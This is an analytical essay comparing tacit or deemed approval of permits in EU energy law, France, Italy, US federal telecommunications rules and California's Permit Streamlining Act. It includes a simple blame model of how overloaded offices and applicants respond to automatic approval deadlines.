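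EU energy law already contained a narrow form of tacit approval. Under the 2023 revision of the Renewable Energy Directive, authorities have one month to decide on a complete application for a solar installation of up to 100 kilowatts. If they do not reply in that time, the permit counts as granted, provided that the installation does not exceed the capacity of the existing grid connection.

For larger projects, the negotiations turned to tacit approval of intermediate steps. Suppose a wind farm needs the views of a roads authority, an aviation authority and a heritage office before a regional government decides on the final permit. If the roads authority misses its deadline, the law treats that step as approved and the application proceeds, but the regional government still has to decide on the permit itself.

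Supporters can point out that in a chain of consents, tacit approval of one step stops the slowest office from holding up all the others, and that a mistake can still be found before the final decision. They also connect faster permits with wider aims. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish energy minister, speaking for the governments, said the deal would help Europe electrify and end its dependence on imported fossil fuels. The European Parliament's *Electricity grids* (2026) argued in July that producing more clean energy at home would help cut prices.

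The delays show that the problem is serious, but not how much of it comes from authorities that fail to answer rather than from incomplete applications, lawsuits or a shortage of staff. Tacit approval helps only when an authority fails to answer. A government that adopts the rule also gives up some control, because an overworked office will lose its say on some projects. The regional government may mistake the missing opinion for a favourable one, so it would need to know that the approval was tacit.

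In September, Euronews' *MEPs push tighter energy permit deadlines, setting up EU clash* (2026) reported that Parliament wanted stricter deadlines than the member states did. They reached a provisional deal on 18 November 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026). The deal allows states to introduce tacit approval for intermediate steps but does not require it, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU deal simplifies energy permits but raises security and heritage concerns* (2026).

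Under the Services Directive, tacit approval is the default, and a state needs an overriding reason to depart from it. The energy deal instead makes tacit approval optional, so a state that prefers to wait for an actual answer can leave it out. Overriding public interest, which justifies withholding tacit approval under the Services Directive, can favour the applicant under the energy deal, because states may presume that renewables and grids are of overriding public interest. States can decline to apply that presumption in order to protect defence, security or cultural heritage.

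States already varied under a rule that bound them all, so they will probably vary more under an optional one. But authorities in every state will have at most three months for solar equipment and storage on the same site, six months for stand-alone storage and recharging stations, and two years for pumped hydropower. Joule Post's *EU Renewable Energy Permitting Deal Cuts Waits* (2026) calculates that the solar limit is a cut of roughly 97% against the worst current waits. The nine-year wait used in that comparison is the maximum for all renewable technologies, so the figure is a poor guide to what a typical solar developer will gain. Joule Post warns more convincingly that meeting the deadlines will still depend on the authorities' capacity.

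The time limit for grid connections is three months, or six where the delay is justified, with a derogation for isolated or small systems. A deadline alone does not make silence an approval, and the reported terms provide for tacit approval only of intermediate steps. EUbusiness mentions no rule granting a connection request when the deadline passes, so developers may still lack permission to connect after three months without an answer.

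There are good reasons to treat grid connections differently from a missing opinion on road access. A grid has limited capacity, and two projects that are each safe to connect alone may overload a line together. If silence counted as approval, an operator that fell behind could be committed to both without having studied either. Developers would also have a reason to file speculative requests, since a larger backlog would make it more likely that some were granted unread. Supporters of a firm rule could answer that operators also cause harmful delays and that developers need a remedy. A penalty for late answers, or a right to take the request to a regulator, would provide one without connecting a plant that nobody had checked.

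The deal still needs a vote in Parliament's industry committee and approval by the full Parliament and the Council. Member states will then have 18 months to transpose it, so they will not have to apply the new rules before mid-2028.

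## Administrative records from France and Italy

France had no general rule of tacit approval when the European Commission reviewed the Services Directive in 2012. A year later its Parliament adopted one that went far beyond service businesses, and ministries had to decide what silence would mean for each of some 3,600 procedures. Their inventory shows how much of the general rule remains after the exceptions. Italy made tacit approval its general rule in 2005, and the main dispute there is whether an application can be approved by silence when the authority should have refused it.

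### Silence as refusal in France

For almost 150 years, French law treated silence as refusal, which gave applicants something to challenge in court. Deguergue (2015), in *Le silence de l'Administration en droit administratif français*, traces the rule to a decree of 2 November 1864. Until then, someone who appealed an official's decision to a minister could wait indefinitely for a ruling. The decree gave the minister four months, after which the person could treat the appeal as rejected and go to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. A 1900 law extended this to every dispute that could reach the court only as a challenge to an administrative decision. Parliament first stated in 1956 that silence amounts to refusal, and confirmed it in 2000.

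But a right to sue is of little use to a parent who just wants to move a child to another school. By 2013 French law already contained about 400 exceptions in which silence meant approval, including the building permit described earlier.

The government reversed the general rule in a hurry, by amending a bill already before Parliament, without an impact study. In August 2013 the prime minister asked the Conseil d'État to examine how to apply the change, but the court finished its study in January 2014, after Parliament had passed the law of 12 November 2013. Under that law, an application counts as approved after two months of silence. The rule has applied to the state since 12 November 2014, and to local authorities and social security bodies since 12 November 2015.

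### What the French rule covers

In *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, senators Portelli and Sueur (2015) reviewed the results eight months after the state began applying the rule. Their figures for state procedures are approximate.

| Effect of silence | State procedures |
|---|---|
| Approval after two months | 730 |
| Approval after a longer period | 470 |
| Refusal, on grounds set out in the statute | 1,800 |
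| Refusal, on grounds the government can invoke by decree | 600 |
| Total | 3,600 |

Parliament made exceptions for several kinds of request. Silence still means refusal when someone asks for a general regulation instead of an individual decision, or for something outside any procedure laid down in legislation. The same is true of complaints, appeals, most requests for money and civil servants' requests to their employer. Parliament also excluded requests whose tacit approval would be incompatible with France's international commitments, national security, constitutional freedoms or public order, and the government lists these procedures by decree. Two months of silence does not, for example, give an applicant refugee status or a gunsmith's licence.

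The government can exclude further procedures because of the "object" of the decision or for "reasons of good administration". It has done so for boat registrations and for adjustments to a disabled student's course. National security and public order are at least identifiable risks, but almost any office could say that good administration requires more time. Portelli told his fellow senators that the phrase was vague. In 2024, a special committee of the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, explained that some of the statutory exclusions protect authorities from difficulty when they cannot answer. Yet the rule was meant to deal with authorities that do not answer.

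The reform raised the number of state procedures with tacit approval from 400 to 1,200, so it changed the effect of silence in about 800, or 22% of the total. The 1,200 procedures are about a third of all state procedures, but they could account for much more or much less than a third of applications, because a form that thousands of parents file each year counts the same as one that a few scrapyards use.

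### Finding the right rule

Portelli and Sueur give the example of a parent dealing with the education system. If the parent asks to move a child to another school in the middle of a stage of schooling, silence means approval after two months. Silence also means approval after three months if the parent requests a place at a school outside the family's catchment area. If the child later applies to the preparatory classes for France's elite colleges, silence means refusal after two months. For a room in student housing, it means refusal after eight months.

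Some of these differences have a clear reason. When the operator of a vehicle-dismantling site applies to renew its approval and gets no answer, the renewal is eventually granted, but an unanswered first application counts as refused after 18 months. Granting a renewal unread is less risky because the authority has already examined the operator.

Applicants also have to find the right office. The approval period starts only when the competent authority receives the application, whereas the period for deemed refusal starts when any authority receives it. An office that receives a misdirected application must forward it, but faces no penalty if it doesn't. Portelli pointed out that if nobody at a small town hall can work out where to send a letter, the approval period may never start.

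The senators' overall verdict was favourable, and they praised the government for completing the inventory on time and publishing a list of procedures in which silence means approval. But there was no equivalent list of exceptions, so citizens had to search 42 decrees for them. The senators asked for a single list, a plain-language guide, and an audit in every ministry to reduce the exceptions, starting with those based on good administration. They also wanted few exceptions for local authorities and social security bodies, where the government had identified about 690 procedures that the rule might cover.

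### The exception and the principle

Deguergue wrote that the exceptions were numerous enough to destroy the principle, and cited a colleague who had counted 1,125 exceptions to the new rule, compared with 500 to the old one. A deputy quoted by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, put the number at more than 700 and feared that the law would make matters more complicated. These totals are so far from the senators' 2,400 that the critics must have been counting different things. During the Sénat's discussion of the review, one member described the reform as legislation for publicity, while another thought that a third of procedures was a reasonable first step.

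The government replied to the deputy that an online table listed the procedures covered and their time limits, which helps applicants whose procedure is in the table. Desprairies (2016) also found the principle hard to read because of its many exceptions, but expected the reform to lead to longer-term changes in how some permits work. In 2023, the French answer to ACA-Europe's questionnaire said that two months of silence leads to an implicit decision, "favourable or unfavourable" depending on the case, which is accurate but no longer sounds like a general rule of approval.

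The critics are right that the law delivered less than promised, but the share of excluded procedures does not show that the rule is too narrow. Few people would want silence to grant asylum or permission to own a gun. The 600 exclusions by decree are easier to question, but even if the government abolished all of them, silence would mean approval in only half of state procedures.

The Sénat has tried to narrow the exceptions. In 2021 it passed a bill to limit the government's power to create them, and in 2024 it put the same provisions into Article 3 bis of a larger bill on economic simplification. The Sénat committee's text placed a six-month cap on the longer periods that the government can set for urgent or complex procedures, and gave authorities fifteen days to carry out some of their duties. In the lower house, deputies adopted Croizier's *Amendement n° 712* (2025), which brought the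 start date forward from two years after promulgation to eighteen months. Deputies rejected Naegelen's *Amendement n° CS1432*, which would have solved the problem of misdirected applications by starting the period at the same point for approval and refusal.

Other deputies opposed extending tacit approval without hiring more staff. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, they proposed replacing the whole article with a report on the staff and equipment that authorities would need. They argued that the government could not cut the number of civil servants, give the rest more work and less time, and then treat their silence as consent. A deadline can make an office that neglects its files work faster, but an office that is silent because it has too few people may approve more applications unread.

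Parliament gave final approval to the Sénat's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026) on 15 April 2026, and it became law on 26 May, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026* (2026), a summary from the Paris public hospitals. The changes to the silence rule described here were proposed at earlier stages of the bill, and the final law may differ.

### Silenzio-assenso in Italy

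Italian lawyers call tacit approval *silenzio-assenso*. Article 20 of Italy's general statute on administrative procedure, Parlamento italiano's *Legge 7 agosto 1990, n. 241* (1990), governs it. The article originally covered only cases listed in a regulation, but a 2005 reform made tacit approval the general rule for applications to public authorities.

The authority normally has 30 days from receiving an application, or up to 90 where the government or a national public body has set a longer period. If it sends no refusal in that time, the application counts as granted, and the applicant does not have to send a reminder or a formal warning.

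Italian law lets authorities stop the clock in several ways. An authority may suspend the period once, for up to 30 days, to obtain information that public bodies do not already hold. Before refusing, it must give the applicant notice of its reasons and ten days to respond, and this notice also suspends the period. Within the first 30 days, it can instead call a conference of all the public bodies concerned. As in France, if an application is sent to the wrong office, the period starts only when the right one receives it.

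The Italian Parliament excluded whole fields of policy from the rule: cultural heritage and landscape, the environment, protection against floods and landslides, national defence, public security, immigration, asylum, citizenship, health and public safety. Article 20 also does not apply where EU law requires a formal decision or where another law treats silence as refusal, and the prime minister can exclude further procedures by decree. An applicant can therefore often tell from the subject alone whether silence will count as approval, which is rarely possible in France.

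These exclusions protect the listed interests only when a citizen applies to an authority. When one public authority needs another's agreement, Article 17-bis applies. Under that article, an environmental, heritage or health body that does not respond within 90 days is treated as having agreed, unless EU law requires an express decision. Another authority still has to make the final decision, as with intermediate steps under the EU energy deal.

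### Whether silence can approve an unlawful application

Suppose a homeowner applies to build three storeys where the local plan allows two, and the municipality never replies. For years the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, gave conflicting answers on whether the homeowner then has a permit. Casilli's *Inerzia della pubblica amministrazione e permesso di costruire* (2026) sets out the two positions.

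Under the older view, which developed in building cases, silence approves an application only if it meets every legal condition for approval. The deadline limits how long the applicant must wait, but the project must still comply with the planning rules. On this view, the homeowner has no permit, however long the municipality stays silent.

Under the newer position, which the court stated clearly in judgment 5746 of 2022, the homeowner has a permit, though an unlawful one that the municipality can annul. Silence counts as approval once the deadline passes if the application meets the formal requirements. It does not if the applicant made false declarations or if the request is too defective to fit any procedure the law provides.

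Supporters of the newer position rely mainly on the wording of the statute. Article 20 sets no extra conditions for tacit approval, and another provision makes refusals issued after the deadline ineffective, which suggests that the passing of the deadline itself creates the approval. The statute also lets authorities annul unlawful approvals, expressly including those that arose from silence. That express inclusion would have nothing to apply to if silence could never approve an unlawful application.

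There is also a practical argument for the newer position, under which the holder has a permit unless the authority annuls it. If a permit existed only when the project complied with every rule, the holder could not be sure of having one until somebody checked the whole project, and the deemed-approval rule was meant to let applicants proceed without that check.

The concern behind the older position is still reasonable. An authority that missed the original deadline may not notice its mistake in time to correct it, especially now that Parlamento italiano's *Legge 2 dicembre 2025, n. 182* (2025) has cut the general time limit for annulment from twelve months to six. An unlawful building could keep its permit because nobody reviewed the application before the original deadline or during the annulment period.

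The Consiglio di Stato adopted the newer position again in judgment 1878 of 9 March 2026, about converting an attic in Abruzzo into living space. After hearing nothing from the municipality, the applicant asked it to certify that the deadline had passed. The municipality refused, saying documents were missing, including those on energy performance. The applicant replied that the application identified the works clearly enough and that the municipality had asked for the documents too late.

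The court agreed that silence can count as approval of a building project that breaks planning rules, but the applicant still lost. The application lacked the designer's declaration that the project met the energy rules, which the building code lists as essential. The court held that the municipality had no duty to decide without the declaration, and that its failure to request the document in time did not make up for the omission. If the missing document had not been on the code's list, the application would have been merely incomplete, and silence could have counted as approval.

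Tacit approval therefore depends heavily on paperwork. An unlawful project can gain it if the file contains every essential document, while a lawful project cannot if its designer forgot a declaration. The designer must also certify that the project complies with the planning rules, so a municipality could argue that any unlawful project rests on a false declaration, which would prevent tacit approval. Unless courts distinguish false declarations from honest mistakes about the rules, this argument could restore much of the older position.

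### The 2026 amendments

The government wrote the newer position into Article 20 through decree-law 19 of 19 February 2026, part of the reforms tied to Italy's EU-funded recovery plan. An Italian decree-law takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within 60 days. Parliament converted this one with law 50 of 20 April (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026).

Under Article 20, tacit approval now fails to arise "only" if the competent authority never received the application or if the application lacks the elements indispensable for identifying what the applicant wants and why. An application to open a shop would presumably fall under the second exception if it gave no address, but not if it gave the address and broke a local rule on shop sizes.

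It is less clear how the test applies to building permits, which have their own rules. In the Abruzzo case, a reader could have identified the attic and the proposed works without an energy declaration. The court cited the new wording but still required the declaration because the building code does. Ance's *Edilizia privata, il Decreto Pnrr è legge* (2026), a briefing from the national builders' association, reports that Parliament did not take up the association's proposal to extend the amendments expressly to building permits. The association believes tacit approval should work the same way for building permits anyway, but that the new certificate probably does not apply to them.

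People with a tacit approval have no decision to show a bank or a buyer, so the authority must now automatically issue an electronic certificate stating that the deadline has passed and the application therefore counts as granted. Where the procedure is not yet digital, the authority must email the certificate within ten days of the approval. If it does not, a formal declaration by the applicant or a qualified designer takes the certificate's place.

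Parliament added the ten-day limit and the substitute declaration when it converted the decree. The substitute is a sensible precaution, because an office that ignored the application may well fail to issue the certificate too. In France, by contrast, Portelli and Sueur found that the applicant had to ask for a certificate. Neither document proves that the project is lawful. In 2022 the Consiglio di Stato used this point to argue that an unlawful application can be approved by silence.

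### Speed and quality of decisions

The French counts and the Italian judgments show which applications can be approved by an authority's silence, but not whether authorities now decide faster or approve more applications that they should have refused.

Portelli and Sueur wrote that the reform was producing faster replies, because authorities had to answer in time to avoid unwanted or even unlawful approvals. They gave no figures. The incentive is real, but an office can meet the deadline by working faster or by refusing applications it has not had time to examine, and both would count as prompt replies.

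The French reform would allow a better test. A researcher could compare decision times before and after November 2014 in the 800 or so procedures that changed, and use the procedures where silence still means refusal as a comparison group. The groups differ, since the government kept the more sensitive procedures out of the rule, but a sudden drop in decision times only in the procedures that changed would be good evidence that the rule sped up decisions. Measuring the quality of decisions would be harder, because it would require reviewing a sample of tacit approvals to see how many the authority would have refused.

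Italian law requires authorities to collect some of the necessary data. They must publish how long their most important procedures actually take, alongside the legal time limits, and a senior official must report each January on the procedures that missed their deadlines. Since April 2026, a parliamentary commission has also had to write an annual report on administrative simplification.

Published processing times could still mislead, because a tacit approval has no decision date. An authority might leave such approvals out of its average or record them as taking exactly the permitted time, and could then appear punctual even if it never read the applications. Counting the new certificates would show how often applications were approved tacitly, at least where the authority issued the certificates.

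## US deadlines after which a permit is deemed granted

A phone company usually needs permission from a city or county to put up an antenna in the United States. Federal law limits how long the local authority can take to decide. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, has turned those limits into fixed numbers of days, known as shot clocks.

The effect of a missed deadline depends on the type of work. Requests to make certain changes to existing towers are deemed granted, so the company can build, and an authority that objects has to go to court. For other sites, the company has to sue, and the missed deadline only creates a presumption that the authority took too long.

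| Request | Time limit | If the authority misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying change to an existing tower or base station | 60 days | Deemed granted |
| Small antenna site on an existing structure | 60 days | Applicant may sue, with a presumption in its favour |
| Small antenna site on a new structure | 90 days | Same |
| Larger site on an existing structure | 90 days | Same |
| Any other larger site | 150 days | Same |

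### Changes to existing towers

Section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012 applies when a company adds, removes or replaces transmission equipment without substantially changing the size of the tower or base station. The permitting authority "may not deny, and shall approve" such a request, so a deemed grant gives the applicant only what the law already required. Under the FCC's rules, the grant takes effect once the applicant notifies the authority in writing, after the deadline, that the request is deemed granted.

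Most of the argument is about which requests qualify. According to the FCC's *Build America* (2025), a notice asking for comment on new wireless rules, a change does not qualify if it exceeds set limits on height, width or equipment cabinets, or involves digging outside the site. Nor does it qualify if it breaks a condition of the original permit or defeats the site's "concealment elements", such as the branches on a tower disguised as a pine tree.

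In 2020 the FCC tried to limit the definition of concealment to sites built to look like something else. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the FCC needed a formal rulemaking to do this, and the FCC has now proposed the same definition as a rule. The definition matters because a dispute over appearance can decide whether a request is granted when the authority does not answer. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that the ruling lets authorities treat many more aesthetic conditions as concealment and refuse changes on that ground. It cites Albemarle County, Virginia, which requires applicants to design their equipment to minimise visibility.

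Local governments challenged the deemed grant in *Montgomery County v FCC* (2015), arguing that it forced them to carry out a federal programme, which the US Constitution forbids. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument because federal law supplies the approval without requiring the local authority to do anything. On this reasoning, a deemed grant is easier to defend than an order telling a county to issue the permit.

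### Other sites and the need to sue

Section 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act leaves local authorities much more discretion. They may refuse a new tower for ordinary planning reasons, but must act on a request "within a reasonable period of time". In 2009 the FCC said this normally meant 90 days for equipment on an existing structure and 150 days for anything else. In 2018 it added the shorter limits for small sites, which typically have antennas of no more than three cubic feet on structures up to 50 feet high.

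These limits are presumptions, so an authority that takes longer can still show that the application needed the time. If the authority misses the limit, the applicant has 30 days to sue, and the court must hear the case quickly. A company that keeps negotiating with a planning officer for another two months may lose its claim.

In 2018 the FCC strengthened the position of applicants for small sites by ruling that a missed deadline is both a failure to act and a presumptive ban on service, which the Act forbids. The FCC expected courts to order the permit in most such cases but left the remedy to them, and their rulings have differed. In a 2022 case against the town of Colonie, New York, a court ordered the town to approve AT&T's application immediately. A year later another court agreed that Berkeley, California, had missed its deadline on a Verizon application but declined to order the permit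 until it had resolved a separate claim.

A lawsuit also costs money, and each small site is worth much less than a large tower. A carrier might sue over a city's general practice of ignoring applications, but it is less likely to sue over one antenna on a lamp post. The presumption is therefore weakest when the delay affects a single small project.

### Stopping the clock

The wireless deadlines run from the day the company submits its application. This is stricter for authorities than the EU's Services Directive, under which the period starts only when the application is complete. A US authority can pause the deadline for an incomplete application, but it has to notify the company early and specify what is missing.

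For a larger site or a qualifying change to an existing tower, a city has 30 days to notify the applicant that the application is incomplete. Suppose a carrier applies on 1 March to swap antennas, and on 21 March the city says that an engineering drawing is missing. The carrier supplies it on 10 April. The city had used 20 of its 60 days, so its new deadline is 20 May. If the drawing is still missing, the city can stop the clock again by notifying the carrier in writing within ten days of its response.

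For a small site, the city must send its first notice within ten days, but that notice resets the clock to zero. If the city had sent one on 9 March about a small antenna on an existing pole, and the carrier had replied on 10 April, the full 60 days would have run from 10 April to 9 June.

A late notice that an application is incomplete does not stop the clock, but the authority can still refuse the application. In *Extenet Systems v City of Cambridge* (2020), the city denied an application as incomplete on the last day of a period that both sides had agreed to extend. The court found no violation of the rules on incompleteness notices, because an authority that sends a late notice loses only its power to pause the clock. The FCC has asked how often authorities point out missing items in several rounds or close to the deadline.

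### What the courts have allowed the FCC to do

Arlington, Texas, and other local governments argued that the FCC had no power to set the 2009 deadlines because Congress had left siting disputes to the courts. In *City of Arlington v FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC. It held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even on the extent of the agency's own power.

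In *City of Portland v United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FCC's 2018 deadlines and its decision not to adopt a deemed grant for these sites. The FCC had written in 2018 that "there may be merit" to a deemed grant, but that the new deadlines and the stronger presumption should be enough. The court found this explanation reasonable and did not have to decide whether the FCC could have adopted a deemed grant.

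That question is harder for the FCC now because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine of deference it had applied in *Arlington*. A court would now look for the best reading of the statute instead of accepting a reasonable one. Section 6409(a) requires authorities to approve, while Section 332(c)(7) requires them to decide and lets applicants sue if they don't. An opponent could fairly argue that Congress has already chosen a lawsuit as the remedy under Section 332(c)(7).

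### The 2025 notice on deemed grants

The FCC reopened the issue on 30 September 2025. In its notice, the FCC asks whether the deadlines are preventing unreasonable delay, whether it should reconsider its 2018 decision, and on what legal basis. One theory it raises is that a long enough delay amounts to a ban on building. The notice contains no proposal to extend deemed grants, although it is often described as one.

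The notice gives little evidence on whether the existing deadlines work. It cites CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, which says that small cell sites have grown by 110% since 2018 and credits the FCC's reforms. But carriers were building their 5G networks in those years and would have needed more small sites anyway. A better test would compare growth in places that already approved permits quickly before 2018 with growth in places that were slow. The FCC also asks commenters what each day of delay costs and whether litigation has fallen, which suggests that it did not have good figures for either.

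Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026) reports that most of the opposition came from municipalities, counties and state associations. The FCC's August 2026 regulatory agenda listed 2 November 2026 as the planned effective date for final rules, with a notice that its dates could change. There seem to be no reports of a final siting order as of early December. Unless the FCC adopts one, the remedy for new wireless sites is still the presumption and the lawsuit.

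### A 120-day limit for fibre

Companies laying fibre-optic cable need permission to dig up or use public roads, and the wireless deadlines do not cover that permission. The FCC's *Build America* (2026), a separate proposal adopted on 25 June 2026, would give state and local authorities 120 days from submission to act on every authorisation a project needs. An authority that missed the deadline would face a rebuttable presumption that it had effectively prohibited service, which section 253 of the Communications Act forbids.

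Commenters had asked for deadlines ranging from 30 to 150 days. The FCC explains that 120 days is the point at which delay starts to make companies cancel or shrink their projects, not its estimate of how long a review should take. This explanation fits the statute, which prohibits barriers to service and does not mention prompt decisions, but the FCC offers little evidence for that exact number. It relies on companies' statements that delays of several months raise costs.

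Crown Castle, which builds fibre networks, reported that the Los Angeles transportation department takes an average of nine months to issue a permit for installing underground fibre. T-Mobile described an Ohio city where 13 departments and 70 people review each application. WISPA, an association of internet providers, said that permits in Ottawa County, Ohio, can take months or years to obtain but are valid for only 90 days, so a builder may struggle to schedule its crews before the permit expires.

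The examples of delay come from businesses that want a deadline, and some are disputed. A provider called Intrepid complained of long delays in several states. Local authorities in Minnesota replied that Intrepid had taken months to complete an application there, and that the city had never stopped communicating with it. Another trade group, ACA Connects, said that most state and local agencies respond to its members in a reasonable time. Leawood, Kansas, processes complete applications in one or two business days. Severe delays may therefore be concentrated in a minority of places. They are still a good reason for a deadline, but a poor basis for estimating how much it would speed up the average project.

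Local governments mostly object on legal grounds. Section 332 expressly requires a decision within a reasonable time, and section 253 does not. They argue that Congress would not have needed to write a deadline into section 332 if a ban on prohibiting service already contained one. The FCC suggests that section 332 may simply set a stricter standard for wireless sites. That is possible, but the FCC must then show that 120 days of silence actually prevents service and is not just inconvenient. The village of Schaumburg, Illinois, accepted the idea of time limits but wanted them to start only when an application is complete.

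The two sides were "still miles apart" in September, as Neenan (2026), in *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting*, reported.

### H.R. 2289

Congress could settle the question of legal authority by writing the deemed grant into the statute, as H.R. 2289 would do for both wireless sites and wired networks. The version in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026) keeps the existing wireless time limits and makes each one cover all the permits a project needs. If the permitting authority misses the limit, the wireless request is deemed granted on the day the authority receives the applicant's written notice of the failure. The applicant can then build without further documents from the authority.

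The bill also limits when an authority can stop the clock. To declare an application incomplete, the authority would have to cite the published rule that requires each missing item. A second notice would have no effect if it named something the first had left out. The authority and the applicant could agree to pause the clock only once, for up to 30 days. A hurried authority could still refuse before the deadline, but any refusal would need written reasons supported by evidence.

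Local governments lobbied hard against the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by 26 votes to 24 in December 2025, but that it had not advanced since April 2026, when the House Rules Committee postponed a meeting on it. Critics quoted by the League of Minnesota Cities objected to construction starting after a missed deadline. A tower or a trench is expensive to undo, whereas a wrongly granted business licence can be withdrawn with little physical work.

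The bill's sponsor, Buddy Carter, conceded on 1 December 2026 that it would not pass in the current Congress (Neenan, 2026, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*). The House sent the president a broader permitting package the same day (Neenan, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Package*). Summaries of that package mention no deadlines for local authorities. Its broadband provisions exempt some federally funded cable projects from federal environmental review.

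### California's Permit Streamlining Act

California has had a much broader deemed-approval law since 1977. The Permit Streamlining Act covers housing, shops and most other development that needs a discretionary permit, but not changes to zoning rules. The authority's silence has a different effect at each stage of the process.

The authority first has 30 days to tell the applicant whether the application is complete. If it says nothing, the application counts as complete. If it lists missing items, another 30-day period begins when the applicant supplies them.

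The authority next reviews the project under the California Environmental Quality Act. It may find that the project is exempt, adopt a short statement that it will have no significant effects (a negative declaration), or prepare a full environmental impact report. It must then decide on the permit within 60 days of an exemption or a negative declaration, and generally within 180 days of certifying a full report, with shorter limits for much new housing.

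A full report is supposed to take no more than a year. An applicant who needs one could therefore wait about a year and a half for a permit to be deemed granted, even if the authority meets that limit. If the authority never finishes the report, the final deadline does not start, and the applicant has to ask a court to order the authority to complete it. A project therefore cannot be deemed approved before anyone has considered its environmental effects, which avoids the main problem that the EU's Court of Justice found with tacit environmental permits. However, an authority can also delay the permit by delaying the review.

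The law also required public notice before silence could approve the project. An authority that had forgotten the permit deadline might well have forgotten the notice too, so the applicant could sue to make the authority give notice, or could warn the authority and then give notice itself. If the applicant gave the notice, the authority had 60 days from that notice to decide.

California's appeal courts disagreed about what the notice had to say. In *Mahon v County of San Mateo* (2006), the court held that the notice had to state that the project would be deemed approved if the authority did not act. An ordinary hearing notice was not enough, so the applicants had no permit. In *Linovitz Capo Shores v California Coastal Commission* (2021), another court declined to follow *Mahon*. The owners of beachfront mobile homes in San Clemente had added second storeys and sought permits for them. The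 court held that the Coastal Commission had missed its deadline and that the ordinary notice was enough, so the permits were deemed approved.

Assembly Bill 130, signed on 30 June 2025, removed the notice requirement, so an applicant no longer has to prove that a notice went out or that it used the required wording. But this also removed a reminder to the authority that time was running out and a warning to neighbours that they might need to object. An earlier version of the rule without such a notice had already raised problems with neighbours' constitutional right to be heard. Assembly Bill 130 also exempted much urban infill housing from environmental review, so those projects reach the final deadline sooner.

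### Relying on a permit nobody issued

No one seems to have counted how many California projects have gained approval through silence. Court cases are a poor substitute for a count, since they leave out applicants who used the threat of deemed approval to get a quick decision and those who gave up because they needed the authority's goodwill for their next project.

The cases show why a builder might hesitate to rely on a deemed approval. Even when the Act deems a permit approved, the applicant still has to persuade the building inspector. If the authority disputes when the application became complete, or says the environmental review was never finished, the applicant needs a court order to get the permit. In practice, the San Clemente owners had to sue for their approval, much as a wireless carrier does under section 332(c)(7), and they lost in the trial court before winning on appeal.

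A lender has even less reason to take the risk. A bank financing an apartment building wants to know that the project is lawful before it pays out any money, and it cannot tell from a developer's letter saying that 60 days have passed whether the developer counted from the right date. A developer who needs a loan can be better off with an ordinary permit issued a few months later than with an immediate approval that the authority denies having given. Deemed approval is more usable for swapping antennas on a tower, because the work is small, the rules define most of what qualifies, and the company can often pay for it without a construction loan.

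## How authorities and applicants respond to automatic approval deadlines

An office that receives more requests than it can read before the deadline can approve the rest unread, refuse them unread, stop the clock, or do nothing and let the law approve them. A small model with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

### An office with more requests than time

Suppose an office receives 100 applications a month, has time to examine 60, and would refuse one in ten if it examined them all. Its head wants as little blame as possible. The head gets 10 points of blame for signing a wrong approval. If the same application is approved because the deadline passed, the head gets only 6, because he can point to the workload and to the legislature that wrote the rule. He gets 1 point for refusing someone who deserved a permit, since that person can usually apply again, and 0.4 for sending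 a letter that says a document is missing.

An unread application has a 10% chance of being bad, so letting it be approved at the deadline brings 0.6 points of blame on average. Refusing it brings 0.9, because the refusal has a 90% chance of being wrong. For a hazardous activity, the blame for wrong approvals might be twice as high. The last column of the table also doubles the blame for wrong refusals, as might happen if courts began to overturn refusals that gave no proper reasons.

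| Response to one unread application | Minor permit | Hazardous permit | Hazardous permit, costly refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign an approval | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Let the deadline approve it | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Refuse it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Stop the clock | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Stopping the clock adds the fewest points in every column at first, but the 40 postponed applications come back the next month along with 100 new ones. By the third month the office has 120 to postpone, and the letters add 48 points, whereas refusing 40 applications a month would add 36. Stopping the clock therefore suits a temporary rush better than a permanent staff shortage, unless enough applicants give up.

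If the law forbids clock-stopping, this office lets minor permits through and refuses hazardous ones. In general, it prefers to refuse when

p × S > (1 − p) × R

where p is the share of unread applications that deserve refusal, S is the blame for a wrong approval by silence, and R is the blame for a wrong refusal. With p at 10%, S has to be more than nine times R. Real officials also care about the public, and they can skim the pile and read the riskiest files first, which beats all four responses if the risk is visible at a glance.

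Applicants can exploit the shortage too. If the office randomly picks 60 of 100 files to read and silence approves the rest, a project that any reader would refuse has a 40% chance of approval. If the developer files five versions of it, the chance that at least one goes unread rises to about 94%. Filing a single version when half the staff are on holiday raises the chance of approval to 70%. The same incentive could lead developers to file speculative requests for grid connections.

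But this works only while the office lets unread files through. Many bad applications raise p, which makes the office more likely to refuse files unread, including those for sound projects. An applicant who expects this would rather give the office more time, and in several of the cases below applicants helped to defeat deadlines meant to protect them.

### Withdrawing and resubmitting under the Clean Water Act

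Under section 401 of the US Clean Water Act, a federal agency cannot license a project that may discharge into the country's waters until the state where the discharge starts has certified that the discharge meets water-quality requirements. The state must act within a reasonable time, and at most a year. If it doesn't, it waives the certification requirement, but the federal agency still decides whether to license the project.

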